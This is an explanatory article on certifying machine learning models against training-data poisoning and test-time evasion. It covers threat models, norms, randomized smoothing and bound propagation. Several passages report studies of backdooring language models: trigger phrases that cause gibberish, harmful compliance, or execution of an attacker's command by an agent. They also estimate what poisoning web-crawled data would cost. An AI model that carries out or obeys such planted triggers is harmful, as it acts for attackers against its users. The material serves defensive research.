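# Poisoning and evasion attacks: how robustness certificates differ for training data and test inputs

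## What can be attacked, and what a certificate promises

Two kinds of attack tamper with data to make a machine learning model give wrong answers. A poisoning attack inserts, deletes or alters examples in the training data before the model learns from them. An evasion attack alters an input to the trained model without changing the model itself. For either kind, a defender can sometimes prove that no attack within a stated budget would change the model's answer to a particular input. This proof is called a robustness certificate. It takes a different form for each attack because poisoning acts through training, while evasion acts only through the input.

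Let D be the training set of labeled examples, x a test input, and A the learning algorithm. People usually separate training, which turns D into a model, from prediction, in which the model turns x into a label. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) treats both steps as a single function of D and x. We write its output, the predicted label, as A(D, x). If training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, A includes the random seed, so the same D and x always give the same label. An evasion attack replaces x with some x′, and a poisoning attack replaces D with some D′. A backdoor attack does both. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, and later puts the trigger into an input.

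### Three attacks on a spam filter

A spam filter that retrains regularly on incoming mail is open to all three. In the most familiar case, evasion, a spammer rewrites a message, swapping common spam words for rarer synonyms, until the filter lets it through. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, point out that this has a natural limit, since a heavily disguised advertisement may sell less. Such limits make it reasonable to assume that x′ stays near x.

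In their poisoning example, a spammer plans to send the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless mail reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words cannot tell the two apart, so training on the harmless message as legitimate mail makes it more likely to pass the advertisement. The attack works only if the filter retrains on the harmless mail before the advertisement goes out. In another version, the attacker sends spam padded with ordinary business vocabulary, and the retrained filter starts to block ordinary business mail.

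In a backdoor attack, the spammer might invent a company name, send many innocuous messages containing it, and wait for the filter to associate the name with legitimate mail. Later spam containing the name then gets through, while other spam still goes to the junk folder, so the filter's owner has little reason to suspect anything.

Poisoning and evasion attacks have both happened outside the laboratory. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe how attackers sent millions of emails around 2016 to poison Gmail's spam classifier. They also report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples, meaning inputs modified to cause a misclassification, among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such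 as cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimization.

### From "causative" and "exploratory" to the NIST taxonomy

Researchers distinguished the two attacks before they settled on the names "poisoning" and "evasion". In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) sorted attacks along three axes. The first was influence. A causative attack alters the training process through the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and uses other means, such as probing the learner, to discover information about it. The second was the kind of harm, which was either letting intrusions through or causing so many errors that the system becomes useless. The third was specificity, which ranged from attacks on one chosen point to attacks on a very general class of points.

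The older terms "causative" and "exploratory" do not correspond exactly to "poisoning" and "evasion". Barreno and colleagues (2010) described each kind of attack as a game. In the exploratory game, the defender picks a learning procedure and the attacker picks a procedure for generating the data on which the trained model will run. In the causative game, the attacker also picks a procedure that shapes the training data. A causative attacker may therefore change D alone or both D and x, as *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) states, so a backdoor attack would count as causative. "Exploratory" was also broader than "evasion" because it included attempts to extract information about the model, which NIST now classifies under privacy.

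The word "poisoning" originally referred to one type of causative attack. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* used it for the injection of specially crafted points into the training data. The paper focused on injection because an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but can often supply new data to it, for instance by sending malware to the honeypots that collect samples. *SoK* (2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, later grouped attacks by their place in the pipeline, from training to inference.

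NIST released a draft to standardize the vocabulary in 2019 and published later editions in January 2024 and March 2025. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

- Poisoning is interference with a model during its training stage. In data poisoning the attacker controls part of the training data; in model poisoning the attacker controls the model's parameters. Only data poisoning is a change to D.
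- Evasion happens at deployment. The attacker modifies a test sample so that it remains similar to the original but receives a different label.
- Backdoor poisoning makes the model behave as the attacker chose on inputs that contain a particular pattern. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

The attacker's goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings. At the other extreme, a black-box attacker can at most submit queries and see the answers. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on agentic systems, which take actions as well as give answers. The draft still classifies attacks by stage, goal, capability and knowledge, and is open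 for comment until December 18.

Poisoning attacks differ in how many predictions they are meant to corrupt. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST lists as availability poisoning, degrades the model's overall performance. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a small number of chosen inputs. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) still uses this distinction and adds backdoors as a further category. The distinction matters for defense because monitoring accuracy will usually reveal an indiscriminate attack, while a targeted attack can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. Between the two extremes they place attacks on a whole subpopulation of inputs, and other researchers have proved that defense against these is impossible in some cases.

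### Why defenders turned to proofs

Most defenses against either attack have been empirical. A researcher proposes a new training method or a detector for suspicious data, runs known attacks against it, and reports that the attacks fail. Such a test covers only the attacks that the researcher ran, and an adaptive attacker can study the defense and design a new attack to get around it.

Evasion defenses have a poor record under that treatment. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Another group broke several defenses that mask the gradient, the derivative an attacker follows to find a damaging change, by substituting an approximation for the hidden gradient. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defenses and argued that anyone who proposes a new one should design attacks specifically to break it. Poisoning defenses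 have fared no better. Severi and colleagues found that some methods for cleaning training data fail on malware classifiers when the attacker plants a backdoor without changing any labels. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) cites the narrowness of attack-specific defenses as the reason to seek provable ones.

A certificate guarantees that every attack within a given budget fails, not just the attacks that were tried. The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses and whatever they know about the architecture, the training data or the defense, because no permitted D′ or x′ changes the answer. Vassilev and colleagues note that randomized smoothing, which classifies by the most common answer over many randomly perturbed copies of an input, reduces accuracy, and that formal verification requires heavy computation. They also still count adversarial training, an empirical method that adds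 adversarial examples to the training data, among the few defenses against evasion that have held up. So certificates have not made empirical defenses obsolete. They give a stronger guarantee, but usually against a smaller set of attacks.

### The general certificate and its two special cases

Let B(D) be the set of all training sets that the attacker could have produced from D, and S(x) the set of all inputs that the attacker could have produced from x. Both sets include the unaltered original. How large they are depends on the budget, which one may state as a number of examples or as a size of change. The general certificate for x is then:

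**For every D′ in B(D) and every x′ in S(x), A(D′, x′) = A(D, x).**

Suppose that nobody can touch the training data, so that B(D) contains only D. What remains is the evasion certificate:

**For every x′ in S(x), A(D, x′) = A(D, x).**

There is now a single trained model, and the proof concerns its behavior in a small region around x. Suppose instead that nobody can touch the input, so that S(x) contains only x. What remains is the poisoning certificate:

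**For every D′ in B(D), A(D′, x) = A(D, x).**

Here the test input is fixed, but the model can change. Each altered training set D′ may produce a different model, and the proof has to cover all of them. There are far too many to check one at a time. If the attacker may delete any 10 examples from a training set of 50,000, there are about 2.7 × 10⁴⁰ possible versions of D′, each of which would need its own training run.

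The general certificate implies both special cases. Those two together don't imply the general certificate, because neither covers a changed training set combined with a changed input, which is what a backdoor attack produces.

Even evasion certificates are hard to compute exactly. Lorenz and colleagues note that deciding whether one holds for a single neural network is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Certifying training is harder, because training involves many forward and backward passes and the attacker can influence many examples at once. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove that even for linear classifiers, it is NP-complete to find a test point's exact robustness to an attacker who can change only training labels. They therefore compute upper and lower bounds on that robustness.

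Many certifiers therefore settle for being sound without being complete. Lorenz and colleagues compute a set containing every output the attacker could cause, and possibly some the attacker could not. If every output in the set is the right label, the certificate holds. If not, a successful attack may exist, or the attacker may be unable to cause any of the wrong labels in the set, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an attack.

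A poisoning certificate can be useful even if the defender's training set D is already poisoned. Under many budgets, if an attacker could turn the clean dataset into D, then D can be turned back into the clean dataset within the same budget. The clean dataset then lies inside B(D), and the certificate shows that training on it would have given the same answer for x. The same reasoning applies to a test input that someone may have altered before it arrived. It fails for one-way budgets, such as when an attacker can only insert examples. B(D) must then include the datasets reached by deleting examples from D.

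### Unchanged answers, correct answers and averages

A certificate guarantees that the answer will not change, but not that it is right. A spam filter that labels every message as legitimate, whatever its training data, satisfies all three of the conditions above for every input and at any budget, yet it catches no spam. If a model misclassifies a message, a certificate for that message shows only that the attacker cannot change the wrong label.

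Lorenz and colleagues include correctness in their condition by requiring every possible output to equal the true label y. This condition can be checked on a test set, where the labels are known. On live mail the true label is unknown, so a certificate can establish only stability.

Certified accuracy, the usual way to report both properties together, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at a given budget. Suppose a filter classifies 950 of 1,000 test messages correctly, and a certifier succeeds on 700 of those 950 and on 20 of the 50 mistakes. The filter's ordinary accuracy is 95%, and its certified accuracy is 70%, since the 20 certified mistakes do not count toward it.

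Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, since the classifier still labels the 700 messages correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. The gap between this limit and the actual accuracy depends partly on the type of attack. An evasion attacker can change each message separately, but a poisoning attacker must choose one D′ for the whole test set. A D′ that causes an error on one message may not cause one on another, so poisoning can do less damage than the individual certificates imply.

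Guarantees about average accuracy are older than certificates and differ from them. Barreno and colleagues describe a 1993 result by Kearns and Li, in which an attacker fully controls a fraction β of the training examples and the learner must find, with high probability, a classifier whose error rate is at most ε. Kearns and Li proved that the attacker can in general prevent this once β reaches ε/(1 + ε), which is about 4.8% of the training data for a target error of 5%.

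A learner that meets such a target has a guarantee about its error rate over the whole distribution of inputs, but not about any particular input. An error rate of 5% means 50 mistakes in 1,000 messages, and a targeted attacker cares which 50. All of them could be invoices from one supplier. A certificate for one of those invoices would rule out a successful attack on that invoice, within the budget, but would guarantee nothing about the other 999 messages.

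## Writing down what the attacker may change

A certificate covers the training sets in B(D) and the inputs in S(x). The threat model defines these two sets by stating precisely what the attacker may change and by how much. It also states what the attacker knows. Without a threat model, a budget is ambiguous. "Up to 100 training images" could mean 100 wrong labels, 100 faintly altered pictures or 100 pictures that the attacker made from scratch, and a proof for the mildest of these may not hold for the others.

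### Which data, and which part of it

Vassilev and colleagues list several things an attacker may control, including the training data, the test data, the model's parameters, and the learning algorithm's source code, down to its random number generator. A certificate about D and x covers only the data. If an attacker replaces a library that the training code uses, A itself changes, and a proof about A(D′, x) no longer describes the deployed system. For a language model, D includes the text it learned from, and x includes prompts and retrieved web pages.

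*Abstract Gradient Training* states that its certificates hold only if training processes the examples in the same order, starts from the same initial parameters and uses the same settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, whether or not anyone has tampered with the data. A team can easily break the condition on settings by accident. If it picks the learning rate by comparing results on the data it collected, an attacker who tampers with that data can influence the learning rate, and the certificate does not cover that. A certificate normally holds whatever the attacker knows, but a defender who relies on a secret, such as a hidden random seed, has to list it as an assumption.

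The threat model must also specify which parts of an example the attacker can change. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the features, such as the pixels of an image, but not the label. A label-flipping attacker controls only labels. A general attacker can insert and delete whole examples, and can therefore alter one by deleting it and inserting a new version.

These restrictions greatly affect how many changes a certificate can cover. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certified closely related ensembles against two of these attackers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it certified at least half of the test images against more than 300 flipped labels, but against no more than nine insertions or deletions of whole images. Part of the gap arises because, when only the labels are suspect, every base classifier can still learn from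 all the images without their labels. A defender who quotes the larger number has to be sure that an attacker can't add images to the training data.

Finally, the two attackers differ in how often they can use their budget. With 10,000 test images, an evasion attacker with a radius of 0.5 may alter every image by up to 0.5, while a poisoning attacker with a budget of 100 examples chooses those 100 once for the whole test set. Collective certificates bound how many predictions a single attack can change, using the fact that all the predictions share it.

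### Distances between inputs

For images, the usual way to limit an evasion attacker is a norm, which turns a change into a single number. Write the image as a list of d pixel values and let δ = x′ − x be the list of changes. Three norms are common:

- The L0 norm is the number of entries of δ that are not zero, or how many pixels changed. (Strictly speaking it is a count and not a norm.)
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), which is ordinary straight-line distance.
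- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign.

Suppose a gray image has four pixels with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8), where 0 is black and 1 is white. One attacker changes it to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). The changes are 0, +0.3, 0 and −0.4, so the L0 norm is 2, the L2 norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the L-infinity norm is 0.4. Another attacker brightens every pixel by 0.1. That change has an L0 norm of 4, an L2 norm of 0.2 and an L-infinity norm of 0.1. An L0 budget of 2 allows only the first attack, while an L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows only the second. The first attack resembles a small sticker on a road sign, and the second resembles faint noise over a whole photograph.

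A certificate in one norm implies a certificate in another, but often a weak one. In d dimensions, an L-infinity change of size ε can have an L2 norm as large as ε√d. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An L2 certificate with a radius of 0.5 covers L-infinity changes only up to 0.5/√784, or about 0.018. It also does not cover changing one pixel from black to white, which has an L2 norm of 1.

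A radius also needs a scale. An L-infinity change of 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1 becomes 25.5 on values from 0 to 255, and the number changes again if the software rescales images before the model receives them. L0 avoids this problem, but for color images one still has to say whether it counts pixels or individual color values.

Norms only approximate similarity. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can be a large change under all three norms, even though a person would hardly notice it. A norm certificate usually doesn't cover such a change.

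### Distances between training sets

Training sets need a different kind of measure, because the attacker may change how many examples there are. Levine and Feizi use the symmetric difference, the number of examples found in exactly one of the two datasets. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, use another measure for bagging, the method that trains many base classifiers on random subsamples and takes a majority vote:

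**max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′|**

Here |D| is the number of examples in D, and D ∩ D′ contains the examples the two datasets share. The result is the smallest number of alterations, deletions and insertions needed to turn D into D′.

The symmetric difference and the bagging measure count alterations differently. Suppose an attacker removes a examples from a dataset of n distinct examples and adds b new ones. The two datasets then share n − a examples, and the altered dataset D′ has n − a + b in total. The symmetric difference is a + b. The bagging measure is max(n, n − a + b) − (n − a), which simplifies to the larger of a and b, because a removal and an addition can together count as one alteration.

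If an attacker alters 100 images in a training set of 60,000, the original and altered sets each contain 60,000 images and share 59,900, so the bagging measure is 60,000 − 59,900 = 100. The symmetric difference is 200 because it counts both the 100 original images and their 100 altered versions.

| Change to 60,000 images | Size of D′ | Images shared | Bagging measure | Symmetric difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
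| 100 altered | 60,000 | 59,900 | 100 | 200 |
| 100 deleted | 59,900 | 59,900 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 inserted | 60,100 | 60,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 deleted, 40 inserted | 59,940 | 59,900 | 100 | 140 |
| 200 inserted | 60,200 | 60,000 | 200 | 200 |

Doubling a bagging certificate does not always give a valid certificate in symmetric difference. A certificate for a bagging measure of 100 covers any 100 alterations but not 200 insertions, even though both have a symmetric difference of 200. To compare two certificates, one should choose a kind of attack and convert both budgets into changes of that kind. For instance, Levine and Feizi's nine insertions or deletions on CIFAR-10 amount to four altered images, with one insertion or deletion left over.

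A label-flip budget counts the labels an attacker changes. Flipping 100 labels counts as 100 changes under this budget and under the bagging measure, but as 200 under symmetric difference. Although the first two counts match, a label-flip certificate for 100 changes is much weaker than a bagging certificate for 100, because it does not cover any attack that alters an image.

Other attackers make a small change to many examples. *Abstract Gradient Training* lets up to n examples change, each by at most ε in its features and at most ν in its label, with a norm chosen for features and for labels. If n is the size of the whole dataset, the attacker may change every example slightly. Measures that only count changed examples suit these attacks poorly because they ignore the size of each change. Making all 60,000 images very slightly brighter gives a distance of 60,000 under the bagging measure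 and 120,000 under symmetric difference, even if nobody could see the change. Replacing one image with something unrelated gives a distance of only 1 or 2, but may exceed any reasonable ε.

It also matters whether a norm applies to each example or to the whole dataset. Levine and Feizi describe a method by Weber and colleagues that measures the L2 norm across all pixels of all training images. On a set of 13,007 MNIST images, its largest reported certificate was 2 pixels. If one pixel means the full range from black to white, an attacker could flip four pixels in the entire training set (√4 = 2), or move every image by an L2 distance of 2/√13,007, about 0.018. Reading the 2 as a radius for each image would overstate the certificate by a factor of 114.

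### Why pixels and examples have no exchange rate

A certificate that covers 100 poisoned training examples and one that covers an L2 radius of 0.5 cannot be ranked by strength. The radius limits how far the attacker can move a single test input from the original. The poisoning budget limits the number of examples but may place no limit on what they contain, and their effect depends on the learning algorithm and on all the other data.

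The difficulty of the two attacks can't be measured on a common scale either, because a poisoner has to get examples into someone's data collection, while an evader has to fool the model with an input that still serves its purpose. So if one classifier has a certified accuracy of 70% at 100 poisoned examples and another has 70% at a radius of 0.5, nobody can say which is more robust. Backdoor attacks involve both kinds of change, so a certificate against them needs both a number of poisoned examples and a radius.

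### How much web data an attacker could reach

A certificate that covers 100 poisoned examples is useful only if a real attacker would struggle to insert more than 100. Researchers had long assumed that attackers could poison training data, without asking how they would do it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how attackers could poison datasets collected from the public web.

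Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. By then, some of the domains have expired and anyone can buy them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two public collections of captioned images. LAION-400M has about 408 million images, so 0.01% is roughly 41,000. In a simulated attack, they replaced 1,000 images without changing the captions, and the resulting model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time.

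They also studied Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time a malicious edit to enter a snapshot before an editor reverts it. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia documents this way, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below that figure.

These numbers describe the web in 2022 and 2023. Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had exploited expired domains in the datasets they checked, and they warned the maintainers before publishing. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader discard any image that has changed. Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. In one collection of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

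### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier work on language models usually assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million tokens of poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poison for a larger model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, and found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed.

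They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every setting with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

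The poison was meant to create a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

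Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the team resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data containing poison that made it switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

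This is a good reason to write a poisoning budget as a number of documents rather than a percentage of the training data. At the average document length in this study, a budget of 0.001% of the pretraining tokens would allow the attacker about 70 documents for the smallest model, fewer than the number that failed, and about 1,500 for the largest, six times the number that worked.

The 250 documents are enough for one simple backdoor, but they are not a general threshold. A better attack might need fewer, so the failure of 100 documents does not show that a model is safe against 100. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors from pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the German one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds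 that the largest model in the study was much smaller than frontier models, and that making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it steal data.

### What later experiments changed

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more harmful backdoor, meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then continued through the later stages of training, using clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

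When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned and the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, it did so on 10.5% of prompts. The backdoor therefore survived clean training. The attack also succeeded more often on larger models, but all three models were trained on the same amount of data, so this does not test whether the number of poisoned examples or their percentage of the corpus matters.

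Their results at lower doses suggest that harder behaviors need more poison. In single runs of the largest model with the rare trigger, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at the full dose and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Souly and colleagues got a much stronger effect with 250 documents, but their target behavior was gibberish. Documents written differently might work better, so 2,500 is no safer than 250 as a general threshold.

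An attacker also has to plant extra documents, because many never reach the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the losses for text posted in public comment sections. In a sample of crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that prepare training data. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider within reach of automated posting.

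Graf and colleagues disagree with Hu and colleagues about the effect of model size. They planted text that favored one company over a rival, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. A model of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one of 709 million kept less than 15%. The two teams used different poison, model sizes and measures of success, so it remains unclear whether larger models retain more or less of the poison.

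A fixed number of poisoned examples can have very different effects depending on the clean data around them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on MNIST with 500 poisoned digits, drawn from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label 7. When they put the patch on test digits of other classes, the model classified 9.8% of them as 7s. When they added 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. They think the clean digits helped the model learn that the patch, not the digit, indicated the label 7.

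Testing only the poisoned examples would have missed most of this danger. The attack uses 500 insertions of the attacker's budget if the 9,000 clean digits were already in D, and 9,500 if the attacker had to supply them too.

A percentage is still convenient for some theoretical work. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) assumes that each training sample is poisoned independently with a fixed probability. The expected number of poisoned samples therefore grows with the dataset, which does not fit an attacker who can plant only a fixed number of documents.

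Given these studies, a budget of a few dozen documents is hard to justify for a model trained on the open web. For a private dataset, the budget should depend on who could tamper with the data. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, although few researchers have studied how feasible an attack through them would be. If 20 contractors each label 3,000 images of a 60,000-image training set, one dishonest contractor could flip 3,000 labels, which is a symmetric difference of 6,000. A certificate for 300 flips would not cover that attack.

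## Certifying a trained model against altered inputs

An evasion certificate applies to a single trained model. One approach uses the model's weights to work out every output it could produce for inputs near a test input x. This is exact for small networks but becomes slow or imprecise for large ones. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's outputs on noisy copies of x, so it works with networks of any size.

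### Randomized smoothing step by step

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form and proved stronger guarantees than two other groups had shortly before. They start from an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier, and use it to define a smoothed classifier g. The output g(x) is the class that f predicts most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each pixel value of x. The certificate applies only to g, so a defender has to deploy g to get the protection.

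Nobody can calculate g exactly when f is a neural network. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies, such as 100, and note the class with the most votes. Call it A.
2. Run f on a much larger fresh batch, such as 100,000, and count the votes for A. The batch has to be fresh because A may have won the first one partly by luck.
3. Use the count to compute p, a lower confidence bound on the true probability that f answers A under noise. With the usual setting α = 0.001, there is at most a 0.1% chance that p is too high.
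4. If p is above 1/2, return A with the radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

**R = σΦ⁻¹(p)**

Here Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Half the area lies below 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and a bare majority gives a radius of zero.

Suppose σ = 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1, and 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph get the label "stop sign". The lower confidence bound p is about 0.990. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, so R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. No change with an L2 norm below 1.16 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, unless this was one of the rare runs in which p came out too high. A change with an L2 norm of 1 could, for example, move 1,000 pixel values by about 8 steps each on a scale of 0 to 255.

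The base classifier has to handle far larger changes than that. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 norm of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194. A network trained only on clean images usually does badly on such input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows certified accuracy falling sharply when the base classifier was not trained on noisy images. The theorem holds for any f, but it gives a useful radius only if f classifies well under noise.

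### The Neyman-Pearson argument

The noisy copies form a cloud of points centered on x. If an attacker moves the input by δ, the cloud moves with it. The original and shifted clouds overlap, and the certifier must calculate how many votes A could lose because of the shift, given only that f outputs A on at least 99% of the original cloud.

An opponent who designs f, subject to that 99%, can assign other answers to 1% of the original cloud and wants this 1% to cover as much of the moved cloud as possible. The best choice is the points with the highest ratio of new probability to old. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that selecting points by this ratio is optimal. They were studying statistical tests, which should detect as many real effects as possible for a fixed rate of false alarms. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre,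 Wu and colleagues, 2026) states their lemma in the form that smoothing uses.

For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and stays constant at right angles to it. The worst possible f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the near side and another class on the far side. This reduces the problem from 150,528 dimensions to one. Noise with a norm of 194 can yield a radius of only 1.16 because only the noise along δ matters, and the noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of 0.5.

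In the stop sign example, the opponent's boundary lies 1.163 beyond x. If the attacker moves the input by 0.5 toward it, A still gets at least 90.8% of the votes. After a move of 1.0 the guaranteed share is 62.8%, and at 1.163 it falls to one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any larger change, some base classifier with the same vote share at x would no longer give A a majority, so the vote share alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. A particular network may be robust well beyond R, but proving it would take more information about that network.

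The randomized smoothing argument counts votes as a share of all noisy copies, so a defender can't leave any out of the count. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, study systems that discard noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure. If a system discards nine copies in ten and one label gets 90% of the remaining votes, that label has only 9% of all the copies, and putting 0.9 into the formula can give a false certificate. In their smallest counterexample, the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found label changes inside radii computed this way for a publicly released filter. Their general remedy is to divide by the total number of copies, including the discarded ones.

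### What sampling costs, and how it caps the radius

Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, the certifier can't conclude that p = 1, because a rare wrong answer may have escaped the sample. After n unanimous votes, the best lower bound is α^(1/n). This puts a ceiling on the radius:

**R ≤ σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))**

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound p | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
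| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of noisy copies raises the largest certifiable radius by less than the one before. A defender who needs a larger radius usually has to raise σ, which makes images harder to recognize. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used 10,000 copies per image, which limits the radius to 0.80 at σ = 0.25. On CIFAR-10, the paper's baseline with that noise level has a certified accuracy of 35.3% at a radius of 0.75 and zero at 1.0, which is above the limit.

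Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one picture from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at this speed would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change g's prediction, but can push the vote close to a tie and make this sampled version of g abstain more often.

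Some recent methods avoid most of the sampling but give a different guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote share from one clean image, then subtract a safety margin set using a separate collection of images. Their certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of that of ordinary sampling. The guarantee is an average over inputs drawn from the same source as that collection, so the stated error rate need not hold for an attacker's input, which comes from elsewhere. Lin and colleagues replace the noisy runs with an approximation that treats most of the network as linear around x, and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. Their confidence bound covers the error from sampling this approximation, but the certificate also depends on the approximation not overstating the network's real vote share.

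### Bound propagation through a small network

Bound propagation requires the network's weights but does not require adding noise. It starts with the range of each input value and works layer by layer, computing ranges that contain every value the network could produce from those inputs.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, and suppose the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The inputs then lie in [0.5, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.6]. The hidden layer has two units, where ReLU(z) means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

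- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The output is the margin m = h₁ − 3h₂ − 0.1. If m is positive, the network predicts A. Without an attack, h₁ = 1.1 and h₂ = 0.1, so m = 0.7.

Under attack, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.3, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3. The smallest margin these ranges allow is 0.9 − 3 × 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.1. Since this is negative, there is no certificate. With a budget of 0.05, the same steps give a margin of at least 0.3, so the certificate holds.

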